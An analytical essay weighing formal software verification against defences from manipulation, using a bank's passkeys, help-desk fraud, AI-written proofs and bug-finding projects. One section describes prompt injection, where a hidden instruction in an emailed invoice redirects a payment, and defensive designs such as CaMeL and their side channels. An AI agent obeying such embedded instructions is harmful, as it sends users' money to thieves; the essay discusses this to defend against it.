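The bank can still remove some of the things a thief would try to get by deception. With a passkey, Benjamin has no password to tell anyone. When he sets it up, his phone creates a pair of linked numbers, sends the public one to the bank and keeps the private one. To log him in, the bank sends a new random number, which the phone signs with the private number. The signed message also includes the address of the website he is visiting.

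If a thief lures Benjamin to a counterfeit site, his phone finds no passkey for that address. Even if it signed a message, that message would contain the wrong address and the bank would reject it. Benjamin can be convinced that the site is genuine and still have nothing useful to type in. One-time codes don't offer this protection, because he can type a code into any page.

In *Provable Security Analysis of FIDO2* (2021), Barbosa, Boldyreva and colleagues proved that WebAuthn, the protocol a website uses to check a passkey, authenticates users as intended. For the other passkey protocol, which connects a computer to a separate security key, they could prove only a weaker property, and they found several design flaws. The protection against counterfeit sites depends on the browser reporting the address correctly, which malicious software on Benjamin's computer could prevent. A thief can still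 persuade him to log in to the real site and send the money himself.

Passkeys avoid Dai's problem because the specification covers only which signatures Benjamin's phone will produce and which ones the bank will accept, not what Benjamin believes or wants. But people lose phones, so the bank needs another way to let them in, which usually means relying on the help desk again.

The American bleach maker Clorox suffered an attack of this kind in August 2023. In a 2025 lawsuit, it alleged that a caller told its help desk they had no password and couldn't connect, and that the agent gave them one without checking who they were. Clorox said the help desk also reset the caller's second login check. Clorox put the damage at about $380 million. Cognizant, which ran the help desk, answered that Clorox had hired it for a narrow set of services, which it had performed reasonably, and that it did not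 manage Clorox's cybersecurity. Passkeys would not have stopped the attack if the same agent could have enrolled a new one for the caller.

The bank could take this decision away from the clerk. Its software might allow a new passkey only after it has warned Benjamin through every contact on file and waited 48 hours without an objection. Someone could prove that the software never breaks this rule, whatever a caller says to the clerk. In HACMS, the operator had to be free to give any command, but a clerk doesn't need the power to reset an account immediately.

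Under this rule, a customer whose phone is stolen abroad might have no access to his money for two days. The bank could make an exception if two employees approve his identity documents. If each accepts a forgery 10% of the time and they err independently, both will accept it 1% of the time. But a forgery good enough to fool one is more likely to fool the other, so the true figure could be close to 10%. A thief who has already taken over Benjamin's email and phone number could also intercept the warnings. With the proof, thieves couldn't talk a clerk into an immediate reset, but they could still try to deceive whoever handles the exceptions.

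### AI agents that read hostile text

AI agents can be deceived too, but engineers can redesign them more freely than they can change clerks. Suppose a clerk tells an AI assistant to pay the invoice that Christine emailed. If the invoice contains a hidden instruction to send $10,000 somewhere else, the assistant may obey. This attack, called prompt injection, works because a language model receives its user's instructions and the text it reads in the same form.

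*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a design that separates the two. One model sees only the clerk's request and writes a short program to find Christine's invoice, read the amount and account number, and make the payment. A second model reads the invoice and extracts those details but can't take any action. The hidden line therefore can't add a step to the program.

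A thief could still put his own account number in a forged invoice. CaMeL therefore records where each piece of data came from and checks it against a security policy before acting. The bank's policy might allow payments only to accounts that Christine registered earlier. Such a policy is much easier to specify than a rule that nobody may mislead the assistant.

On AgentDojo, a collection of simulated tasks for AI agents, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantee, while an undefended system completed 84%. CaMeL typically needed nearly three times as much text from the models. Its guarantee rests on an argument about the design. Nobody had formally verified the code when the paper appeared, so a bug could still let an attacker in.

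CaMeL also has side channels. If a program requests a web page once for every unit of a secret number, the page's owner can learn the number by counting the requests. Someone has to write the policies too, and if these are too strict, the assistant will keep asking the clerk for permission. A clerk who sees fifty requests a day may start approving them without reading them.

Stricter designs are less useful. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner et al., 2025) describes an agent that can only choose from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. With eight actions, each choice conveys at most three bits, much like the limit Ammann proposed. Such an agent could direct a customer to the right form but couldn't summarise his emails.

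Summaries remain a problem for CaMeL as well. If a forged email says that Christine has changed her bank account, the assistant can accurately summarize it without breaking any policy. The clerk may then believe the summary and register the new account by hand.

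## What proofs cost now and what else the effort could buy

Until recently, most people could dismiss proof solely because of the work it took. Proving seL4 correct took researchers about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). The kernel has about 10,000 lines of code, so each year of an expert's work covered about 500 lines.

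Suppose a bank's login system has 50,000 lines of code and an expert costs $200,000 a year. At seL4's rate, the proof would take 100 person-years and cost $20 million. The bank in an earlier example lost $4 million a year through its server. If the proof halved that loss, it would save $2 million a year and take ten years to pay for itself, and the bank would probably replace the system before then.

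AI has since made proofs far cheaper. But it has also made other defences cheaper, so the bank still has to compare them.

### Proofs about 123 libraries

The clearest evidence on cost is the project that Anthropic and Theorem announced in October 2026. They avoided writing specifications from scratch by starting with fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of partly random inputs to find crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project does this for many open-source libraries. To fuzz an image decoder, a programmer writes a short piece of code, called an entry point, that passes the test data to the decoder. The test already includes a modest specification, which is that the decoder must not crash.

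Claude turned these tests into formal statements that, for any input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check the programmer wrote into the code), according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). A fuzzer can try billions of inputs, but the number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits.

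Claude then wrote proofs for 239 entry points in 123 libraries, and Rocq checked them. The proofs concern the compiled instructions for a RISC-V processor rather than the source code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. RBC-Ukraine puts the total length of the proofs at about 180 million lines and a typical proof at about 600,000, three times as long as the whole seL4 proof. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) gives a total of a billion lines.

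Some proofs were impossible at first because the code was wrong, so Claude patched the code and proved the new version. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), some of these bugs had gone undetected for years. One was a counter that could fall below zero and make a decompression program write outside its memory. Another program read outside its memory only after a particular sequence of file operations. Claude also found a vulnerability in libexpat, a popular library for reading XML files, and a logic error that let someone bypass a restriction on loading files.

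Anthropic reported that the work took a few weeks, and its post has 15 authors. If all 15 had worked full-time for six weeks, that would be 90 person-weeks, or less than two person-years. This excludes the cost of computing and whatever tools Theorem had already built, but it is still very little labour for 239 theorems about real software.

However, the theorems are much weaker than seL4's. A decoder that turned every photograph into a black square would satisfy the specification, unless the fuzz test contained an assertion about the picture. The proofs also cover only single-threaded programs, which do one thing at a time, running with a fixed amount of memory on a model of Linux. The bank's login server would probably fall outside these limits, because it serves many customers at once and most likely runs on an Intel or Arm chip, for which a compiler produces different instructions. A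 proof about one entry point also doesn't cover the parts of a library that the entry point never uses.

Anthropic could not prove some of the targets it tried. It is publishing the specifications for those, along with the proofs for programs that needed no changes, and has invited others to check the work.

Other results also suggest that writing proofs is no longer the slow part. In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, Cook recalls a 2005 estimate that putting one page of an undergraduate textbook into a form a computer can check took about 40 hours. At that rate, converting OpenAI's 166-page proof about the equations of fluid flow would have taken 6,640 hours, more than three years of full-time work, but it took 17 hours.

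*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) reports that a general coding agent, without help from an expert, proved all 4,257 lemmas (intermediate theorems) at the core of Iris, a system for reasoning about programs that share memory. It also proved all 318 lemmas of another library, of which earlier AI provers had proved barely one in eight. Not long before, Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* had found that Claude Code was surprisingly good at such proofs but still needed an expert as its project manager. The Iris lemmas had been public for years, so the agent may have seen some of the original proofs in training. More importantly, human experts had already decided what all those lemmas should state.

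### Why the specification becomes the bottleneck

Suppose proving a component takes 100 days, of which 90 go on the proof and 10 on writing and reviewing the specification. If AI makes the proof 100 times faster, the job takes 0.9 + 10 = 10.9 days. If AI then makes the proof another ten times faster, the job still takes 10.09 days. After that, only faster work on the specification would save much time.

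Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes a project that had reached this stage. Most of the human labour went into statements and definitions, which took dozens of rounds of review. People had to review them by hand because no proof checker can determine whether a formal statement means what its author intended. This is easy for a short mathematical theorem, but for a whole cryptographic protocol someone may have to read a thousand lines of Lean. Succinct still found this considerably easier than checking every argument in the original paper.

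*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) provides the best evidence of how often people get specifications wrong. It studies CLEVER, a set of 161 small programming problems, each with an English description and a formal specification written by a person. An AI agent has to write its own specification from the description and prove it equivalent to the human one. It also has to write a program and prove it correct.

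When CLEVER was new, the best AI systems completed the whole process for 1 of its 161 problems. Sosso and colleagues tried three newer agents, built on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. By CLEVER's own scoring, the best of them completed 59. But most of the remaining failures were due to errors in CLEVER, where 80 of the 161 human-written specifications were wrong. CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted all of these findings. When judged only on whether its own specification was a reasonable reading of the English and its program provably met that specification, the Claude agent succeeded on 151 of the 157 solvable problems.

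Fifteen of the faulty specifications used "and" where they needed "if … then". The bank could easily make the same mistake by writing "a name has at most eight letters and the server stores it exactly" when it means "if a name has at most eight letters, then the server stores it exactly". The requirement must hold for every possible input, and the "and" version is false for any nine-letter name, so no program can satisfy it.

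A mistake like this does little harm, because the proof fails and somebody looks for the reason. A specification that is too weak is more dangerous. The bank's intended rule doesn't mention names longer than eight letters. The original faulty loop stores names of up to eight letters exactly, so it meets the rule, and an AI could validly prove this even though "Benjaminx" would still open Benjamin's account. In the CLEVER study, the Claude agent wrote programs that provably met 34 of the wrong specifications. Attempting the proofs exposed only about half of the errors, while comparing two independently written specifications exposed most of them.

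Each of these problems involved a single function, and a bank's payment system would be far harder to specify. But CLEVER's specifications probably got less careful review than a bank would give its own. AI agents also found the mistakes, so AI is helping with specifications as well as proofs.

An AI is less help when the English is ambiguous. If the bank tells it to lock an account after three wrong passwords, that could mean three in a row or three since the customer joined, and both are easy to specify. In a run with extra guidance, Claude failed to match the human specification on 24 CLEVER problems where the human version was sound. Sosso and colleagues then asked it for up to four readings of each problem, and it matched the human version on only nine. An AI can list possible meanings, but someone at the bank has to know which one the bank wants.

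Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe the same change in *The proof is in the spec*. They discuss an engineer at Anthropic who had a model formalise some of the company's code and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but point out that it doesn't prove the code correct. They expect that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficulty will lie in choosing specifications, models and assumptions. Their firm earns money from that kind of work, which gives them a reason to hold this view, but the CLEVER audit supports it.

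The Anthropic and Theorem project avoided the bottleneck because programmers had already spent years writing fuzz tests for other reasons. Few comparable collections exist for stronger properties, such as a rule that only authorised staff can move money.

### When the paper, the protocol and the code may differ

Even a good specification may not describe the program people run. FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic built with EPFL, MIT and the firm StarkWare, is a useful example because its developers openly acknowledge this gap.

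A customer who sends a question to an AI company can't tell which model answered it, and the company could save money by using a cheaper one. With FlashProve, the company attaches a certificate to the reply, and the customer runs a verifier program to check that a particular model produced the reply. The developers proved in Lean that the protocol is sound, meaning roughly that a false claim won't pass. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the team will not promise that the paper, the protocol in Lean and the running code all agree, so somebody has to compare them by hand.

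There are two verifiers. One is slow and written in Lean, and the developers proved that it accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. The other is written in C++ and meant for daily use. The two agreed on every certificate the team tried, which is good evidence but not proof. The program that produces the certificates has no formal proof. A mistake in it shouldn't make the Lean verifier accept a false claim, but it could reveal something about the model that the company wanted to keep secret.

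The certificates also require about 72 times as much computing per graphics processor as ordinary use. So a protocol can take a lot of computing to run even when a proof about it takes little effort.

With more work, developers can prove that their code matches the model they verified. Category's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes how a blockchain firm first proved a property of a model of its balance checks, and later proved that the C++ function was equivalent to the model. The bank should ask for this second proof, because thieves attack the code.

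### Finding bugs with the same AI

The bank could instead use its AI budget to search for bugs. In April 2026, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues announced Project Glasswing in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. The project gives defenders access to Anthropic's strongest models to find and fix flaws in important software.

The models soon found flaws faster than people could deal with them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) summarises an analysis by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck. By 2 November, the project had produced 37,966 candidate flaws. Anthropic's public ledger listed 7,349 of them, or 5,276 after Garrity removed duplicates and withdrawn reports. Developers had fixed 217 of these, about 4%. Since September, Anthropic had added 4,613 entries to the ledger but marked only 15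 more as fixed. At that pace, fixing the rest would take over 50 years, although the ledger may not yet include all repairs.

Human attention is the scarce resource. In October Anthropic said its staff had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities. It has since sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for everything, which leaves the checking to people who are often volunteers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the download tool cURL, received 45 reports. By early November he had analysed 34 of them, found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities, and confirmed six as low-severity.

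Companies that own their code and employ engineers to repair it do much better. *AI thinks different* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying the company has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Mozilla made 423 fixes in a month. A bank with its own engineers is in a similar position for its own software, but not for the free libraries its software depends on.

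Proof could relieve maintainers of some of this work. They have nothing to do when a proof covers code that needed no changes. When the code is wrong, an AI can sometimes prove that too. In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026), every reported result is a machine-checked proof or refutation. If Stenberg's 34 reports had come with proofs that the code violated a specification he had agreed to, he wouldn't have had to work out which were real. He would still have had to write or accept the patches, and somebody would have to run the proof again whenever he changed the code.

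Anthropic has also compared ways of finding logic bugs, in which software breaks a rule it is supposed to follow without necessarily crashing. The researchers took 21 known bugs, including nine in the database SQLite and eight in an image library, and gave Claude Mythos 5 the code as it was before the fix. The model could submit up to 1,000 inputs in each of three attempts. It scored if one of the inputs made the old and repaired versions behave differently. In half the trials, the researchers also told it which rule the code was supposed to obey. Help Net Security gives the results:

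| Method | Bugs found from the code alone | Bugs found when told the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Code review by an AI agent | 11 | 20 |
| Informal proofs, which no proof checker examines | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution, which works out what inputs lead down each path in the program | 0 | 2 confirmed, of 13 the model found by reading the code |
| Fuzzing | 0 | 1 |

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) concludes that the simplest methods worked best. This favours starting with bug-finding rather than formal proof, since the bank could have an agent review its code this week without learning Rocq.

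The difference between the two columns matters more for deciding priority. Knowing the rule nearly doubled what code review found and raised informal proofs from 8 bugs to all 21. Writing down what a program is supposed to do is the hard part of a formal proof, but the table suggests that it is worth doing even without the proof. Tolmach and Klaus likewise point out that a formal model can help with fuzzing and with testing later versions of the code. If the bank isn't sure whether to pay for proofs, it could pay for specifications first.

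Newer models are also better at guessing the rules. With code review alone, Claude Opus 4.5 found 5 of the 21 bugs and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of this improvement may come from memory, because the newest models could describe at least eight of the ten oldest bugs without seeing the code. But of the nine bugs that were unfamiliar to every model, Opus 4.5 found one and Mythos 5.2 found five. The best model still missed four of those nine, and a real program also contains bugs that nobody has put in a test.

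Category's experience supports using proof. In the first few weeks of modelling its design in Rocq, the firm found a bug before anyone had written the program, and it reports that its proof work turned up errors that Claude Opus 4.8 had missed. This evidence is limited, because firms choose which successes to publish and stronger models have appeared since. Still, trying to prove something forces people to state assumptions that a reviewer can overlook.

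The informal proofs also turned up more than 100 new bugs in the Linux eBPF verifier, a program that decides whether other programs are safe to run inside the operating system's kernel. The verifier is a gatekeeper like those Tegmark and Omohundro want to put in front of powerful AI, though it is much simpler and doesn't require a proof. Any gatekeepers that people are going to rely on are strong candidates for being proved first.

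### Whether proof takes anything from work on manipulation

All the alternatives discussed so far compete with proof for the same engineers and computing. Critics worry that proof also takes effort from work on manipulation, but it can do so only if someone gives up some of that work to pursue proof.

At the bank, proofs and help-desk security compete mainly for money. The head of security has one budget, and $200,000 spent on a proof can't be spent on better identity checks at the help desk. But a proof can also free money for the help desk if it reduces what the bank spends on emergency patches.

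Researchers can't easily switch between proving software secure and studying manipulation. Somebody who has spent ten years learning to write specifications has no special skill at running experiments on persuasion, and a psychologist would need years to become useful in Rocq. Some work requires both kinds of expertise. For example, the rule that no new passkey takes effect for 48 hours needs someone who understands both impostors and formal specifications.

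Computing could in principle go to work on either proofs or human weaknesses, but it speeds up proof more. A proof checker can check millions of attempts without human help, and *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* notes that its verdicts can also serve as rewards in training. There is no comparable automatic check for attempts to protect a clerk from a persuasive caller. Google DeepMind's experiments on manipulation needed more than 10,000 human participants, and extra computing would not have increased that number in proportion.

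How much a verification grant takes from work on manipulation depends on how the funder would otherwise have spent the money. Suppose a foundation gives $1 million to a verification project. If it would otherwise have spent 20% on manipulation, 50% on other computer security and 30% on something unrelated, the grant costs work on manipulation $200,000. It would be wrong here either to count the whole million as a loss or to say that the two fields never compete. Nobody seems to have measured these shares.

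So the competition is strongest inside organisations that have to defend themselves and much weaker between research fields. Critics would have a better case if they could point to a bank that had neglected its help desk because it was paying for proofs, but so far hardly any bank could have afforded proofs.

### Who would pay for proofs anyway

In late 2025, Dougherty wrote in *Can we secure AI with formal methods* that nobody does this kind of work by default. By November 2026, Keles was writing that AI had made formal verification mainstream and that the number of startups had risen sharply. Metz names three of them, &Truth, Axiom and Logical Intelligence, and says OpenAI and Anthropic have the same aim. &Truth hopes to verify software in hours or days.

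Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, gives three good commercial reasons for this: programmers no longer fully understand the code that AI writes for them; AI makes verification easier; and once writing programs is very fast, the remaining gains come from making sure they are correct. Kleppmann would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it. Blockchain firms have an even more direct reason, since a flaw in their code can let a thief take money immediately. The Ethereum Foundation paid for part of the CLEVER audit.

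But companies won't pay for everything worth proving. Suppose 1,000 banks use the same free library, and a $1 million proof would save each bank $5,000 a year. Together the banks would gain $5 million a year, but no single bank has a reason to spend $1 million to save $5,000 a year. The volunteer who maintains the library can't pay either. If the banks can't organise to share the bill, a government or charity could do a lot of good by paying it.

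How much good a grant does depends on what would have happened without it. If somebody else would have proved the library two years later, the funder's $1 million buys two years of protection, worth $10 million to the banks. If an AI company would have done it next month to advertise its model, the same grant buys one month of protection, worth about $400,000. Now that there are proofs for 123 libraries, the second case is no longer far-fetched for simple properties such as not crashing, but it is still unlikely for properties that need long discussions with the software's users.

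Public and charitable funders were supporting this work before the market grew. DARPA paid for HACMS, and in 2025 it was still promoting formal methods for military systems. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has moved towards cybersecurity. The Beneficial AI Foundation, a charity, backs Signal Shot, which Gavran cites as an attempt to verify a major application from end to end. If commercial firms take over the easier proofs, these funders can spend more on work that has no obvious customer.

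*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* suggests verifying widely used programs of fewer than 200,000 lines, with a definite plan for getting people to adopt the result. The plan matters because verified code doesn't protect people who keep running the old version. The paper also suggests tools that fit into programmers' ordinary work and more test problems for AI systems that write specifications and proofs. Old languages need attention too, because banks still depend on COBOL, and a language like that may lack the precise mathematical definition needed to prove anything about its programs.

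Test problems look like an especially good use of charitable money. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* explains that writing one takes expertise in programming, specification and proof, so existing sets contain only hundreds of problems. The audit of CLEVER, one of these sets, found that half of it was wrong. Paying experts to write and check a few thousand specifications would cost little compared with proving an operating system, and they would help everyone who uses AI to write proofs.

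*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* also recommends other measures that cover larger programs and deliver results sooner than verification, especially for organisations with few resources. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds likewise calls verification an important part of the portfolio.

### What society should do and what one person should do

Society can pay for proofs and for work on manipulation at the same time, and should pay for each as long as the next dollar prevents more than a dollar of harm. Whether one researcher should spend next year proving software is a separate question. At seL4's prices, proofs would have cost more than the harm they prevented for nearly all software. At the prices suggested by Anthropic and Theorem's project, proofs of simple security properties are probably worth paying for in a large number of shared libraries,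 but proofs of fuller specifications are still expensive.

A researcher should ask what would happen without her. Suppose an expert in Rocq would prevent $3 million of harm a year by proving libraries secure, but if she left, a startup would hire somebody else who would prevent 90% of that harm. Her contribution is $300,000. If she could prevent $500,000 of harm by designing account-recovery rules that a persuasive caller can't bypass, and nobody else would do it, she should switch, even though proving the libraries secure is still worthwhile for society. She should have stayed a year earlier, when there was no startup to replace her.

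A psychologist who studies fraud has much less reason to change fields. She would be a beginner at proof, where AI is quickly taking over the routine work, and would leave a field that still needs people to design experiments.

For each grant, funders who want to reduce the harm from AI have to estimate how much companies will prove on their own. A funder who expects companies to prove their own software soon should look first at free libraries, specifications and the help desk. There is a stronger reason to keep paying for proofs if the funder thinks commercial enthusiasm will fade, or will stop at proofs that programs don't crash.
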